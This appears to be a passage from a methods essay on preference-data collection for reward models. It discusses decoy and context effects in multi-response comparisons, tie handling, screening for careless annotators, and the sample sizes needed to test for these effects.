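When annotators see three or more answers, the collector should randomize which answers appear together as well as their positions. Otherwise one model's answers might repeatedly appear beside weaker versions of themselves. Randomization makes these groupings less systematic, but a decoy can still affect an individual label. Checks for position bias won't detect this effect. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so annotators favoured neither position overall, but that average doesn't measure the effect of other responses.

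Some efforts to save annotators time could bring old errors into new labels. For *Seed1.5-VL*, reward models rank the responses first to guide the annotators. If an earlier reward model had learned to overrate long answers because of vote splitting, its rankings might lead annotators to overrate them too. This risk is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

Collectors should let annotators record a tie and should keep the individual votes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has no tie button, but it creates ties by averaging the three ratings that agree most and rounding to a whole number. If two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other, the average is one third, which rounds to zero, a tie. NVIDIA released the tied samples but didn't use them to train its reward models, so a two-to-one majority can disappear from the training data. A tie button would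 distinguish annotators who see no difference from annotators who disagree, but fitting the ties properly requires a model with a third outcome.

A useful record would contain every response shown, its position, the model and settings that produced it, the annotator, and the order in which they saw the sets. Storing these details costs little compared with labelling, and without them nobody can later check for context effects or regroup the responses.

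Knowing the source of each answer can also help identify careless annotators. Cai and Li propose showing users answers from two different models. If attentive users prefer the first model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right),$$

where $\eta$ is 0 for someone who picks at random and 1 for someone fully attentive. If $\mu$ is 70% and a user chooses the first model 60% of the time, the estimate of $\eta$ is 0.5.

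The method needs models that differ, so it works poorly for the near-identical pairs that are hardest to label. With 100 choices, the standard error of $\eta$ is about 0.25 when $\mu$ is 70%, but about 1 when $\mu$ is 55%, which makes the estimate useless. The method could also misclassify users with unusual taste as careless, because the main analysis assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone. Removing those users would make the data look more consistent by excluding a minority.

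### Testing for context effects

A collector can measure context effects by showing the same two answers, A and B, with a randomly chosen third. The third answer could be:

- a near-copy of A
- a worse version of A
- an unrelated answer as strong as the near-copy
- an unrelated answer as strong as the worse version

The unrelated answers are controls, and the test needs two because a near-copy and a worse version differ in strength. The collector should then repeat the test with versions of B, in case the effect is different for answers like B.

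When annotators see responses A and B with a third that is either a near-copy of A or a worse version of it, they should choose a favourite and then rank the other two. If a near-copy split A's votes, it would reduce A's share of favourites but not the proportion of annotators who rank A above B. If a worse version created an attraction effect, it would raise that proportion. Separate two-way comparisons can confirm that people consider the version meant to be worse to be worse than A.

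The number of judgements needed depends on the size of the effect. If a share $p$ of the $n$ people who choose either A or B choose A, the variance of the estimated log-odds is about $1/[n\,p(1-p)]$. To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, the required number in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left[\frac{1}{p_1(1-p_1)}+\frac{1}{p_2(1-p_2)}\right].$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Near an even split, each fraction in the brackets is about 4. A shift of 0.10, the size of the pooled similarity effect among AI judges, requires

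$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 8}{0.10^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

choices of A or B in each group. A shift from 50% to 60% is much easier to detect. The change in log-odds is $\ln(60/40) = 0.405$, so

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (4.00 + 4.17)}{0.405^2} \approx 390 .$$

These totals leave out people who choose the third answer. If one in five does, it takes about 7,900 judgements to get 6,300 choices of A or B. Four groups would then need 31,500 judgements, equal to 13.5% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. That is a lot of labelling, but a large project could manage it and still use many of the labels for training. If the collector analyses rankings instead, every judgement that orders A and B counts.

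The calculation also assumes independent judgements. If the collector assigns whole prompts to groups, and each prompt gets 20 judgements with a correlation of 0.05, the required number of choices nearly doubles. Assigning the third answer at random within each prompt avoids most of this increase. It also allows comparisons within prompts, where the average shift among the AI judges was only 0.03. Detecting a shift that small would take about 70,000 choices per group.

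A smaller pilot could start with prompts on which annotators split almost evenly between A and B, where a decoy should have the most influence. AI judges would make the test much cheaper. Bakshi and colleagues' experiment already included near-copies and matched controls, so the main addition would be a deliberately worse version of one answer.
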